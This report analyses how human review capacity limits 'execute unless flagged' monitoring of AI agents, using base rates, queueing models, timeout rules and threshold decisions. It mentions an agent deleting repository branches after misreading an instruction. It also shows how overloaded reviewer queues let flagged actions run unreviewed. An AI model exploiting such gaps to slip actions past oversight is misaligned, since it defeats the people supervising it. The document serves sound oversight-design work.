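# Human review capacity when AI agents act unless flagged

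## What it means for an agent's actions to run unless flagged

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task by acting on a computer system, reading the results, and choosing its next step. The model produces only text. Some of that text is a *tool call*, a structured request such as "delete this file" or "send this payment" that the software around the model carries out. An agent fixing a bug may make dozens of tool calls in a few minutes as it reads files, installs a package, and runs tests repeatedly. A company with many agents can generate tens of thousands of calls a day.

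Nearly all of these actions are harmless, and the occasional harmful one need not involve malice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, mentions an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository because it misread an instruction.

People can guard against such actions in two broad ways. Under *approve first*, an action waits until a person approves it. Under *execute unless flagged*, it goes ahead unless a monitor or a person stops it. The *monitor* is an automated check, which may be a set of rules, a trained classifier or another AI model. It usually gives each action a risk score and *flags* the action if the score passes a set level, called the *flag threshold*. Flagging an action means blocking it, holding it, or sending it to a *reviewer*, who is a person. A model that does the reviewer's job is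 called a *model reviewer*.

The harm an execute-unless-flagged system lets through depends partly on the monitor and partly on *review capacity*, the number of flagged actions that reviewers can judge properly in a given time. A monitor can easily flag more actions than a team can review, and protection against the unreviewed ones then depends on the system's rule for handling them.

### Consent and exception

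Requiring a person to approve each action before it runs works fine for a handful of actions. As agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve every one, a point that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats as settled. People could approve a high-level plan instead of each step, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that they would then have no chance to catch a wrong argument in a single command.

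When people do approve an agent's actions step by step, they mostly say yes. Claude Code's users accept 93% of the prompts they see. Most of what an agent proposes is fine, so a careful person would accept most of it too, and the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agent permissions, warns designers not to treat a run of approvals as a sign of what users prefer when they may just be tired.

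Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, faced the same choice in aviation decades ago. They call "approve first" *management by consent* and "execute unless flagged" *management by exception*. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference moved toward exception when time was short, when workload was high, or when the task mattered little. Low stakes are a sensible reason to let automation go ahead. Time pressure and high workload are more problematic reasons, because they also make it harder for a pilot to notice that the automation has done something wrong.

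*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea of review by exception to early management writers. Among them was Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that an assistant should go over a manager's reports and point out the exceptions, both especially good and especially bad. Computers later replaced the assistant. Taylor's manager also received a condensed summary of everything else, but a reviewer who sees only flags does not, and so has little sense of what normal activity looks like.

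For a finer scale, writers on automation usually turn to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale's ten levels run from a machine that gives no help to one that ignores its supervisor. In the version that Dekker and Woods print, level 5 is approve first, where the machine carries out its suggestion only if the supervisor approves. At level 6 the machine goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes the action within a limited time, so a supervisor who does nothing lets the action happen instead of stopping it. At level 7 the machine acts and then must report, and at level 8 it reports only if someone asks.

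An execute-unless-flagged system does not fit neatly on this scale because it adds a monitor, and the scale describes only one machine and one person. An unflagged action runs at something like level 7 or 8, while a flagged one may drop to level 5 or 6. The monitor's threshold therefore determines how much say a person has over each action.

### Where the stop comes

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds agents, describes three common patterns: approval before execution, review after it, and agents that run freely until a risk signal halts them. In the third pattern, the halt can be a refusal or a pause, and these two designs place very different demands on people. The *timeout rule* separates all of these designs in practice. It determines whether the system runs or refuses a flagged action that nobody reviews in time.

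The simplest design is a monitor that blocks flagged tool calls before they run. The agent gets a refusal and can look for another way to do the task. Claude Code's auto mode works like this, as does Codex Auto-review, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). No person has to review a flagged action, so the timeout rule is in effect always "refuse", and a shortage of reviewers cannot let the action through. The drawback is that the monitor sometimes blocks harmless work. This is usually a minor problem because someone can run the action later, though an urgent security patch would be an exception. A wrongly permitted action may be impossible to undo, so reversibility matters most for the actions that the monitor fails to flag, which run with nobody watching and can only be repaired afterwards, if at all.

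A monitor can instead hold a flagged action to give a reviewer time to decide. The *veto window* is the period in which a reviewer can still stop or undo a flagged action. The timeout rule determines what happens to actions that nobody reviews before the window closes. If they run, the arrangement is level 6 on the old scale, and flags beyond the reviewers' capacity have no effect. If the system refuses them, overload causes tasks to fail, which gives the people who own those tasks a reason to want a looser monitor.

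AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of design advice from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, lists approval workflows without a timeout or fallback as a common mistake, because agents then stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. A second reviewer helps when the first is away, but much less when the whole team is behind.

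Software can also limit how much work stops while an action awaits review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the system trace which of an agent's planned steps depend on the held action, suspend only those, and let the rest continue. Once the reviewer decides, the system checks the suspended steps again, since conditions may have changed. With less work held up, the review window can be longer, which matters a good deal when the action can't be undone.

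Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, gives an example of a short veto window. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three pilots. The short window was not the only fault, since the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. But because the action was irreversible, operators had to do any checking within those ten seconds.

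Even with a longer window, reviewers still have to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods put working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a proposed system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only exceptions. Stepping in early was hard for the controllers to justify and added to their workload, but stepping in late meant taking over a situation that might already be going wrong. Automatic flags left this dilemma in place, because they moved the judgement into a device whose threshold typically came too early or too late. Holding an agent's tool call puts less pressure on the reviewer, since the action waits while an aircraft keeps moving. But some of the pressure returns if the agent keeps working around the held step or a customer is waiting on the result.

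The remaining design lets the flagged action run and sends it to a reviewer afterwards. If the reviewer does not respond, the action stands, unless the system automatically undoes unconfirmed actions. The veto window lasts as long as the action can be undone. That could be months for an edit to a file under version control, which keeps earlier copies, and roughly zero for an email to a stranger. A leaked password falls in between, because its owner can change it but cannot undo what an intruder has already done with it. The window also shrinks as later work builds on the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

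Even a reversible action needs someone with the power to reverse it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists among its controls the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back staged actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises a more basic objection: people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by looking at outputs alone, so someone has to assess the work while it is going on. This is a good argument against relying only on later review, but it is weaker for minor, reversible actions, where an error found a week later does little harm.

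Deployments can mix the designs. AWS suggests three tiers, in which low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run with the operator's knowledge, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. This is difficult because a rule or a model has to sort the actions before they run. For example, a deleted branch can be recovered only if someone has a copy, but the command to delete it looks the same either way.

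### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 0.01%. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions (its *recall*) and misses the other 10% (its *miss rate*). It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless actions (its *false-positive rate*).

These numbers are invented. The false-positive rate is in a realistic range, since Anthropic measured 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees. The base rate is more doubtful, because people can count only the harmful actions they find.

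The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and misses one. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,990 harmless actions, or about 500. Of the roughly 509 flags a day, only 9 are on harmful actions, so the monitor's *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 1.8%. At three minutes a flag, review takes about 25 hours a day, more than three people can do in full eight-hour shifts.

In general, for *N* actions a day with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*:

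flags per day = *N* × [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

precision = *b* × *r* / [*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

The term *b* × *r* stands for harmful actions that the monitor flags, and the term (1 − *b*) × *f* for harmless ones. In the example the harmless term is more than fifty times the larger. Changing one number at a time shows what follows for the reviewers:

| Case | Flags a day | Harmful among them | Precision | Review hours a day |
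|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 25.4 |
| Recall rises to 100% | 510 | 10 | 2.0% | 25.5 |
| Recall falls to 50% | 505 | 5 | 1.0% | 25.2 |
| Harmless actions double | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 50.4 |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.05% | 59 | 9 | 15% | 2.9 |

A monitor that caught every harmful action would add three minutes to the day's review work. It would be well worth having because it would stop the tenth harmful action, but it would not shorten the queue. In practice, better recall often makes the queue longer, since the easy way to improve recall is to lower the flag threshold, which also flags more harmless actions.

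*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a single security officer. Its computers produce a million log records a day, or 100,000 events at ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions. A detector that catches every intrusion still needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real, close to the figure for the agents above. Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions. Several detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

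The fallacy in the title is judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare its target is. In the example, 98% of flags are wrong, even though the monitor flags only 0.5% of harmless actions. Someone who hears only the 0.5% figure may well assume that a flag is nearly always right. The results for unflagged actions can mislead in a similar way. All but one of those 99,491 actions are harmless, but with no monitor at all, 99,990 of every 100,000 actions would be harmless anyway.

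Axelsson acknowledged two weaknesses. The frequencies were assumptions, and the claim that operators would stop trusting a detector if even half its alarms were false rested on studies of power stations and mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The choice of unit also matters, because an agent that goes wrong may take several harmful actions in a row, and a single flag could then be enough to bring a reviewer to the whole episode. Flags from one session may also take less than three minutes each when someone reads them together. Both effects would help, but the work would still grow with harmless activity. Axelsson expected that growth to continue, because faster computers produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

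When reviewers can't read every flag within the veto window, the outcome depends on whether the system runs or refuses the unread actions. Suppose reviewers read only half of the 509 flags in time, in no particular order, and judge each one correctly. On average, they miss 4.5 of the 9 flagged harmful actions. If unread actions run, 5.5 harmful actions take effect each day, including the one the monitor missed, so only 45% of harmful actions are stopped even though the monitor flags 90% of them. If the system refuses unread actions, only the one the monitor missed takes effect, but about 250 harmless actions fail each day because nobody reviewed them. The choice of half is arbitrary. The real share depends on how unevenly flags arrive and how long they wait, which queueing theory can model.

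## What queueing theory says about an overloaded review queue

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting for service. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed its classical models in the 1910s to measure congestion in telephone systems. *Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) notes that planners in manufacturing, telecommunications and services still use them to decide how much capacity they need. In a review queue, flags correspond to calls and reviewers to operators. The models show how long a flag waits on average and what changes when flags arrive faster than people can read them.

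### Waits below capacity

The standard model for a queue with several servers is the M/M/c queue. Flags arrive independently and at random (a Poisson process), at an average rate of λ an hour, and *c* reviewers take them from a single queue in order of arrival. Each reviewer completes an average of μ reviews an hour when busy. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. The model also assumes that every flag waits until it is reviewed and that reviewers work at the same speed regardless of queue length. Either assumption may fail in agent review, but the model is enough to show the main effect.

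*Utilisation* is the rate at which review work arrives, divided by the rate at which reviewers can do it:

ρ = λ / (*c* × μ)

When ρ is below one, the queue settles into a steady state. The Erlang C formula then gives the chance that a new flag finds every reviewer busy. With *a* = λ / μ, it is

*P*(wait) = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) / [(1 − ρ) × (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)!) + *a*ᶜ / *c*!]

and the mean wait before a review starts is

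mean wait = *P*(wait) / (*c* × μ − λ)

The denominator of the second fraction is the team's spare capacity, in reviews per hour. For two reviewers, the first formula simplifies to 2ρ² / (1 + ρ).

The organisation in the earlier example has 509 flags a day, or 21.2 an hour. Suppose it keeps two reviewers on duty around the clock and each does 20 reviews an hour. Together they can review 40 flags an hour, so utilisation is 53%. A new flag has a 37% chance of waiting, spare capacity is 18.8 reviews an hour, and the mean wait comes to about 1.2 minutes. The review itself then takes another three minutes on average. The same two reviewers fare very differently as the flags increase:

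| Flags an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.2 | 53% | 37% | 1.2 minutes | 2% |
| 30 | 75% | 64% | 3.9 minutes | 12% |
| 36 | 90% | 85% | 13 minutes | 44% |
| 38 | 95% | 93% | 28 minutes | 66% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 96% | 58 minutes | 81% |
| 40 or more | 100% or more | – | grows without limit | – |

Going from 21.2 to 38 flags an hour adds 79% to the work and makes the mean wait about 24 times as long. Reviewers can't use quiet hours to work ahead, so the backlog from a busy hour stays until they have spare capacity to clear it, and that capacity has fallen from 18.8 reviews an hour to 2. At 38 flags an hour, one more flag an hour adds half an hour to the mean wait.

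The last column matters most for a veto window, and the mean can hide it. At 30 flags an hour, a mean wait of four minutes looks comfortable against a ten-minute window, yet about one flag in eight waits longer than ten minutes. (The share waiting longer than a time *t* is *P*(wait) multiplied by *e* to the power −(*c* × μ − λ) × *t*.)

At 40 flags an hour or more, the queue has no steady state and the formulas no longer apply. Doubling the agents' harmless activity would be enough to reach that rate, because the monitor would then raise 1,009 flags a day, or 42 an hour. The backlog would grow by about 49 flags a day. On the first morning this would look like an ordinary busy spell, but after a week a new flag would wait more than eight hours.

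Arrival rates can also rise while the number of agents stays the same. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team whose agents send requests for help to a backlog that people clear at a limited rate. In that model, agents make more requests per completed piece of work as the code accumulates unresolved defects and shortcuts.

Sharing one queue also shortens waits. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) explains that separate queues waste capacity because one server can sit idle while another has a backlog. If the two reviewers receiving 38 flags an hour between them kept separate queues, the mean wait would be 57 minutes instead of 28.

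Larger teams can also run closer to full capacity. The tutorial gives a square-root rule for staffing. If the incoming work would keep *R* people constantly busy, the team needs *R* + β√*R* people, where β depends on how much waiting is acceptable. With β at 1, a team with enough work for 100 reviewers needs 110. Each is busy 91% of the time, and only about 22% of flags wait. A team of two with enough work for one is busy half the time, yet a third of its flags wait. Larger teams have this advantage only if any reviewer can judge any flag. If only two reviewers understand database commands, they need as much spare time for those flags as a team of two would.

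### What the timeout rule does in overload

Now suppose the agents triple their activity to 300,000 actions a day, with the same base rate and the same monitor. Flags arrive at 63.6 an hour and the two reviewers can still handle 40. Over any long period the unreviewed share is at least

1 − 40 / 63.6 = 37%

This follows from counting alone. It doesn't depend on random arrivals, exponential review times or the order in which people read.

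The monitor flags 27 of the day's 30 harmful actions. If reviewers judge every flag they review correctly but don't prioritize the ones that look most dangerous, about 10 of the 27 go unreviewed. When the system runs unreviewed actions after a timeout, those 10 take effect, along with the 3 that the monitor missed. The system then stops about 17 of the 30 harmful actions, or 57%, although the monitor's recall is 90%. If it refuses unreviewed actions instead, only the 3 missed actions take effect, but about 557 harmless actions fail every day because no one reviewed them.

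More generally, when a system runs what nobody reviews, the share of harmful actions it stops in overload is at most

recall × (*c* × μ / λ)

unless reviewers have some way of picking out the dangerous flags. Doubling the flags from there halves the protection.

The 37% is a minimum, and a careless design can do much worse. Suppose the system runs any action not vetoed within ten minutes, and reviewers work through the flags in order without discarding expired ones. The backlog grows by 23.6 flags an hour. After about 17 minutes it holds more than ten minutes of work, and from then on every flag has expired by the time a reviewer opens it, so the reviewers are fully occupied but stop no actions. Removing expired flags from the queue, or at least moving them to a separate list for later repair, avoids this.

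The Erlang A model describes call-centre queues in which each waiting customer has limited patience and hangs up when it runs out. *The Number of Overlapping Customers in Erlang-A Queues* (2023) notes that the model becomes Erlang C if the hang-up rate is set to zero. A veto window corresponds to a caller's patience, but the window is usually fixed, whereas patience in Erlang A varies randomly from caller to caller.

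*A one-dimensional diffusion model for overloaded queues with customer abandonment* (He, 2013) gives simple approximations for overloaded queues. The share of customers who give up is about (ρ − 1) / ρ, where ρ is utilisation. Here ρ is 63.6 / 40 = 1.59, so the share is again 37%. The wait before service is about the mean patience multiplied by the natural logarithm of ρ. If flags stayed reviewable for two hours on average, those that reached a reviewer would wait about 56 minutes, and the queue would typically hold about 47 flags. With only a few reviewers, the approximation works well only when patience is much longer than a review, so it would be rougher for a ten-minute window.

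In these formulas, the wait depends on patience but the share of flags lost does not. For a team in permanent overload, a longer veto window therefore only makes the reviewed flags wait longer.

Call centres often accept overload on purpose. Where staff cost more than delay, according to He, managers may set capacity somewhat below demand, because the callers who hang up relieve the queue and everyone else gets tolerable service. An agent's flagged action also relieves the queue when it expires, but if it then runs, an action the monitor flagged has gone ahead without review. The waiting list for organ transplants, He's other example, is a closer comparison. Patients wait for years because there are too few donors, and some leave the list because they die or become too ill for surgery.

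### Refusing what nobody can reach

Besanson (2026) applies this reasoning in *SARC* (state, action space, reward and constraints), a framework for agent software that turns legal and business obligations into checks that run while the agent works. Some checks hand an action to a human operator. Besanson models these hand-offs as an M/M/c queue and compares the mean wait with the "reversibility window", the time in which someone can still undo the action without growing cost. If no operator can act within the window, the system must refuse the action. Besanson argues that letting the action run instead would make the human check useless under load.

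In the paper's worked example, a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more wait up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system denies any order the manager doesn't answer in that time. The framework also ties the design of checks to staffing. A check that sends more actions to people raises utilisation, so a sensible choice of what triggers a hand-off depends on how many operators there are. When the queue is too slow, the options are to add operators, change what triggers a hand-off, block that class of action, or accept refusals.

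Comparing the mean wait with the window is too lenient a test, as the case of 30 flags an hour shows. A designer would do better to set a limit on the share of flags that expire. Refusing an irreversible action when its flag expires is a sound default even if the queueing model is wrong, because it doesn't rely on a forecast of the wait.

In Besanson's algorithm, an operator's refusal lets the agent plan again, but a timeout ends the whole run, so one unread flag can waste an hour of good work. If the agent were allowed to continue, it might try something similar and raise another flag. If half of all timed-out actions came back this way, the 63.6 new flags an hour would become about 87 in total, and the unreviewed share would rise from 37% to 54%. Besanson suggests giving the agent's planner the constraints so that it proposes fewer actions that violate them. In a saturated system, halving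 the number of flags this way may help more than hiring reviewers. The framework was tested on a simulated purchasing task meant to check the mechanism, so it is unknown how often real planners would avoid such actions.

### Bursts

A review team can have enough capacity on average and still fall behind for an afternoon. Flags from agents are unlikely to arrive independently, since one faulty agent can repeat the same mistake many times in a minute, and one bad software update can affect every agent at once.

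Kingman's approximation, which the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, shows how much this matters. For a single reviewer,

mean wait ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(*C*ₐ² + *C*ₛ²) / 2] × τ

where τ is the mean review time. *C*ₐ² measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are (their variance divided by the square of their mean), and *C*ₛ² does the same for review times. Both equal 1 in the standard model. For one reviewer at 90% utilisation and three minutes a review, the mean wait is then 9 × 1 × 3 = 27 minutes. If *C*ₐ² is 9, it becomes 9 × 5 × 3 = 135 minutes, with the same number of flags a day and the same reviewer.

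Flags that come in groups of five on average, with the groups arriving at random, produce a value of 9, so that value is not extreme. Because nearly all of the delay comes from this clustering, training reviewers to take exactly three minutes every time would bring *C*ₛ² to zero but reduce the wait only from 135 minutes to about 122.

Suppose one agent in the two-reviewer example goes wrong and raises 60 flags within a minute. The pair needs 90 minutes to review them, so an unrelated flag that arrives just afterwards waits about that long. Ordinary flags keep coming at 21.2 an hour, which leaves capacity for 18.8 reviews an hour to clear the backlog. The queue therefore takes over three hours to return to normal, even though utilisation over the whole day rises only from 53% to 59%. With a ten-minute review window, the reviewers would get to about 7 of the 60 flags in time.

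A longer veto window does help here, because the overload ends. With a window of four hours, reviewers could reach every flag in the burst. A reviewer who recognised the 60 flags as one fault could also pause the agent and deal with the burst in a few minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tools that group similar records for this kind of work. It also recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, and slowing agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. Slowing or pausing agents reduces λ directly and can take effect within minutes, even at night, when extra reviewers may be hard to find.

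Another way to contain a burst is to limit how much of the queue any one source can fill. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes this for institutions that receive large amounts of AI-generated material. Each verified submitter gets an allowance, and submissions beyond it carry an extra cost and take a separate path. Applied to agents, an allowance would stop one broken agent from delaying everyone else's flags. The paper acknowledges that the separate path also has limited capacity, so a second queue forms there if too many submissions take it.

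The monitor could also take the state of the queue into account. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study social media, where a post stays up or comes down by default and people review only a selection. They cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. Platforms typically send a post to review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng show that fixed limits send too many posts when reviewers are overloaded and too few when they are idle.

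Their rule sends a post to review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine's guess for the rest of its lifetime outweighs the delay that another review would impose on later posts. The rule estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that as posts stay relevant for longer, the average loss under this rule grows only with the square root of the longest lifetime, while relying on the machine alone or sending everything to people can lose in proportion to the lifetime itself. The proof assumes that human reviewers are always right. It also leaves open whether it is safer for an agent's flagged actions to run or fail by default when the rule keeps them out of review and no person sees them.

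### Which flag to read first

If the monitor produces a risk score, reviewers can read the most severe flags first. First come, first served is fair to customers, but fairness doesn't matter for flags. Reordering shortens the wait for some flags and lengthens it for others without adding review capacity, so the benefit depends on how well the scores pick out the harmful ones.

In the overloaded example, 63.6 flags arrive an hour, reviewers can handle 40, and the window is an hour or more. Suppose the highest-scoring half of flags contains 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewers who take the highest scores first can get through nearly all of that half and about a quarter of the rest. They reach 23 of the 27 flagged harmful actions a day, compared with 17 under first come, first served. If unreviewed actions run, the number of harmful actions taking effect falls from 13 to 7 a day. The 80% figure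 is invented, and ranking by score would not help if scores above the threshold were no guide to which actions were harmful.

Hospitals have tried severity-first reading with AI that looks for urgent findings on medical scans. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) models this practice for the US Food and Drug Administration. In its main case, one radiologist takes ten minutes a scan and 10% of patients have the urgent condition. The AI catches 95% of those patients (its sensitivity, or recall) and wrongly flags 11% of the others, which are the average rates for 82 devices that the agency had cleared. Reading flagged scans first saves each patient with the condition about 2 minutes at 30% utilisation and about an hour at 80%, so it helps a busy team much more than one with plenty of slack. The paper suggests that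 its method would also suit cybersecurity alerts, which resemble agent flags more closely than scans do.

Some evidence also comes from practice. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which the median time to detect bleeding in the brain fell from 512 minutes to 19.

The danger is that urgent cases the AI scores too low will wait longer, because everything else now goes ahead of them. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. With AI prioritization, the average time to a report for a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding, fell from 80.1 minutes to 35.6, but the longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178. Tuning the AI to miss fewer cases didn't shorten the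 longest time, partly because it then marked many more healthy scans as urgent.

Sending an X-ray to the front of the queue once it had waited too long helped more. This simple rule cut the longest time to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 38.5 minutes. The longest time is a single case out of many thousands, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is expected.

This repair is less certain to work for agents. In the simulation, the worklist emptied once a day. In a permanently overloaded queue, low-scored flags would keep reaching the waiting limit and moving to the front, so reviewers would soon be reading mostly old flags in order of arrival again. Without the limit, reviewers would never read the lowest-scored flags. If actions go ahead when their flags are unread, reading the most severe flags first then has the same effect as raising the flag threshold until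 the team can read every flag. Decision models treat that choice of threshold directly.

### Do reviewers keep the same speed?

These calculations hold μ fixed at 20 reviews an hour, but real workers react to a queue. If they speed up, the system may be safer than calculated, or it may only appear safer.

*The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) examined how workload affected speed in a large American teaching hospital. Across 17,000 trips, the staff who move patients between departments worked about 3% faster when load rose by 20%. Among 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, a 10% rise in load was associated with stays shortened by about 20%, or more than two days. The speedup didn't last, and after a week in which load was one percentage point above average, stays lengthened by about 2%, or roughly six hours.

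A 10% rise in sustained overwork was also associated with a 2% rise in the risk of death, and the early discharges that came with high load were associated with slightly more deaths afterwards. The study controlled for how ill patients were, but it observed one hospital and couldn't assign workloads at random. Length of stay is also a poor proxy for how fast someone does three minutes of reading, since a patient can leave early without anyone working faster. The transport job is a closer measure of working speed, and the effect there was small, but the hospital kept no record of transport errors.

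Later work makes the direction of the effect less certain. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* used two years of records from 203 California hospitals and found that stays grew longer as beds filled, until a tipping point after which hospitals discharged patients early. Delasay and colleagues report that the study also found a second tipping point at 93% occupancy, beyond which stays lengthened again.

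Their review compares such results and concludes that no single response dominates. Drivers at a busy toll booth have their change ready, so each payment is quicker. Call-centre agents slow down after a long run of calls without a break. When people review flagged AI actions, there is no equivalent to drivers getting their change ready, so any speedup has to come from reviewers working harder or checking less.

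Checking less may not show up as an obvious error. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that overworked doctors in a trauma department generated less revenue per patient, as measured by the share of patients they recorded as high-severity, plausibly because they recorded less of what they saw. A hurried reviewer could similarly approve a command without opening the file it changes.

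Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who is perfect for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a test set of 125 agent actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan notes that the result follows from the assumed decline, and that experiments are needed to measure how people's accuracy falls over a session.

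In the worked example, the two reviewers would have to cut each review from 180 seconds to about 113 to keep up with 63.6 flags an hour. Careful reviewers reading in order of arrival get to 63% of the flags. If unread actions run, hurrying helps as long as a quick review is at least 63% as likely as a careful one to catch a harmful action, which seems quite possible for simple commands. If the careful reviewers read the highest-scored flags first, they already reach 23 of the 27 harmful actions, and the threshold rises to 85%. If the system refuses unread actions, hurrying cannot stop any additional harm. It would allow several hundred more harmless actions a day, but the timeout would have refused any harmful action that a hurried reviewer approved.

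## What decision models say about where to set the flag threshold

Lowering a monitor's flag threshold sends reviewers more of the harmful actions, along with many more harmless ones. Decision models compare the harm a review would probably prevent with the resources the review uses. The best threshold depends heavily on whether reviewers have time to spare.

### When reviewers have time for everything

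Suppose that unreviewed actions run and that there are always enough reviewers. An action is harmful with probability *p*, and a harmful action causes a loss *L*. A reviewer who looks at a harmful action catches it with probability *q*. The review costs *c*, which covers the reviewer's pay and any delay to the agent's work. On average the review prevents a loss of *p* × *q* × *L*, so it is worth doing when

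*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*q* × *L*)

The best flag threshold is therefore *c* / (*q* × *L*). Say a three-minute review costs $3, a harmful action costs $10,000, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful actions they see. The threshold is then 3 / 9,000, or one chance in 3,000. In the running example, one action in 10,000 is harmful, so reviewing every action would cost $3 per action and save an average of 90 cents. Reviewing a flagged action with a 1.8% chance of being harmful also costs $3 but saves about $160 on average.

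In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for an agent that must choose between acting and asking a person. If the person is always right, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being correct falls below 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). They prove that only this threshold minimises expected cost, provided the agent's probability estimates are accurate. Expected cost rises with the size of any constant bias in those estimates.

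A language model that answers only "flag" or "don't flag" also has a threshold, but nobody chose it. To measure such thresholds, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models prediction tasks built from real records, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, then asked whether it would act on its prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Two other models escalated so readily that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, and newer models may well behave differently, so a team would have to measure it for each monitor.

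Stating the penalties for errors and escalations in the prompt helped some models. When the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without being told the penalties, and 87% of the time with the penalties and more reasoning. The researchers also trained a small model on worked calculations using the penalties, and it chose correctly every time except in one borderline case. But the prompt included the accuracy figure, and without it the model's score fell to about 84%. A monitor in use doesn't have that figure, so someone has to estimate how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful, which is hard when only one action in 10,000 is.

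### When reviewer time is fixed

A company can't hire a reviewer for just an afternoon, and in the short run it pays its reviewers whether or not they are busy. The loss from reading one flag is therefore the harm they could have prevented by reading another.

Suppose the team has *T* minutes, and flag *i* takes *t*ᵢ minutes to review. The team wants to choose the flags that add up to the largest prevented loss, the sum of *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ, without using more than *T* minutes. The solution is to rank flags by

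loss averted per minute = *p* × *q* × *L* / *t*

and work down the list until the time runs out. If a reviewer spent a minute on a low-ranked flag while a higher-ranked one went unread, moving that minute to the higher-ranked flag would prevent more harm. Mathematicians call this the fractional knapsack problem, and *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses its solution to decide which AI-scored cases go to people. Strictly, the argument requires that reviewers can divide a flag into parts. They can't, but this matters little when each review is a tiny part of the day.

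Ranking flags by the loss averted per minute of review can produce a different order from ranking them by risk alone. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of mistakes. One flag has a 10% chance of being a $20,000 mistake and takes half an hour to check, so checking it averts $1,800 on average, or $60 a minute. Another has a 2% chance of being a $5,000 mistake but takes only one minute to check, which averts $90 on average. Ranking by risk alone would put the first flag ahead, even though checking the second averts more per minute.

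The ratio at which time runs out is the *shadow price* of review, usually written λ. It is the loss that one more minute of review would avert. The rule for a single flag becomes

*p* > λ × *t* / (*q* × *L*)

which has the same form as before, with λ × *t* in place of the cost *c*. When reviewers have spare time, λ is zero and they should read anything that might matter. When they don't, the threshold rises with λ.

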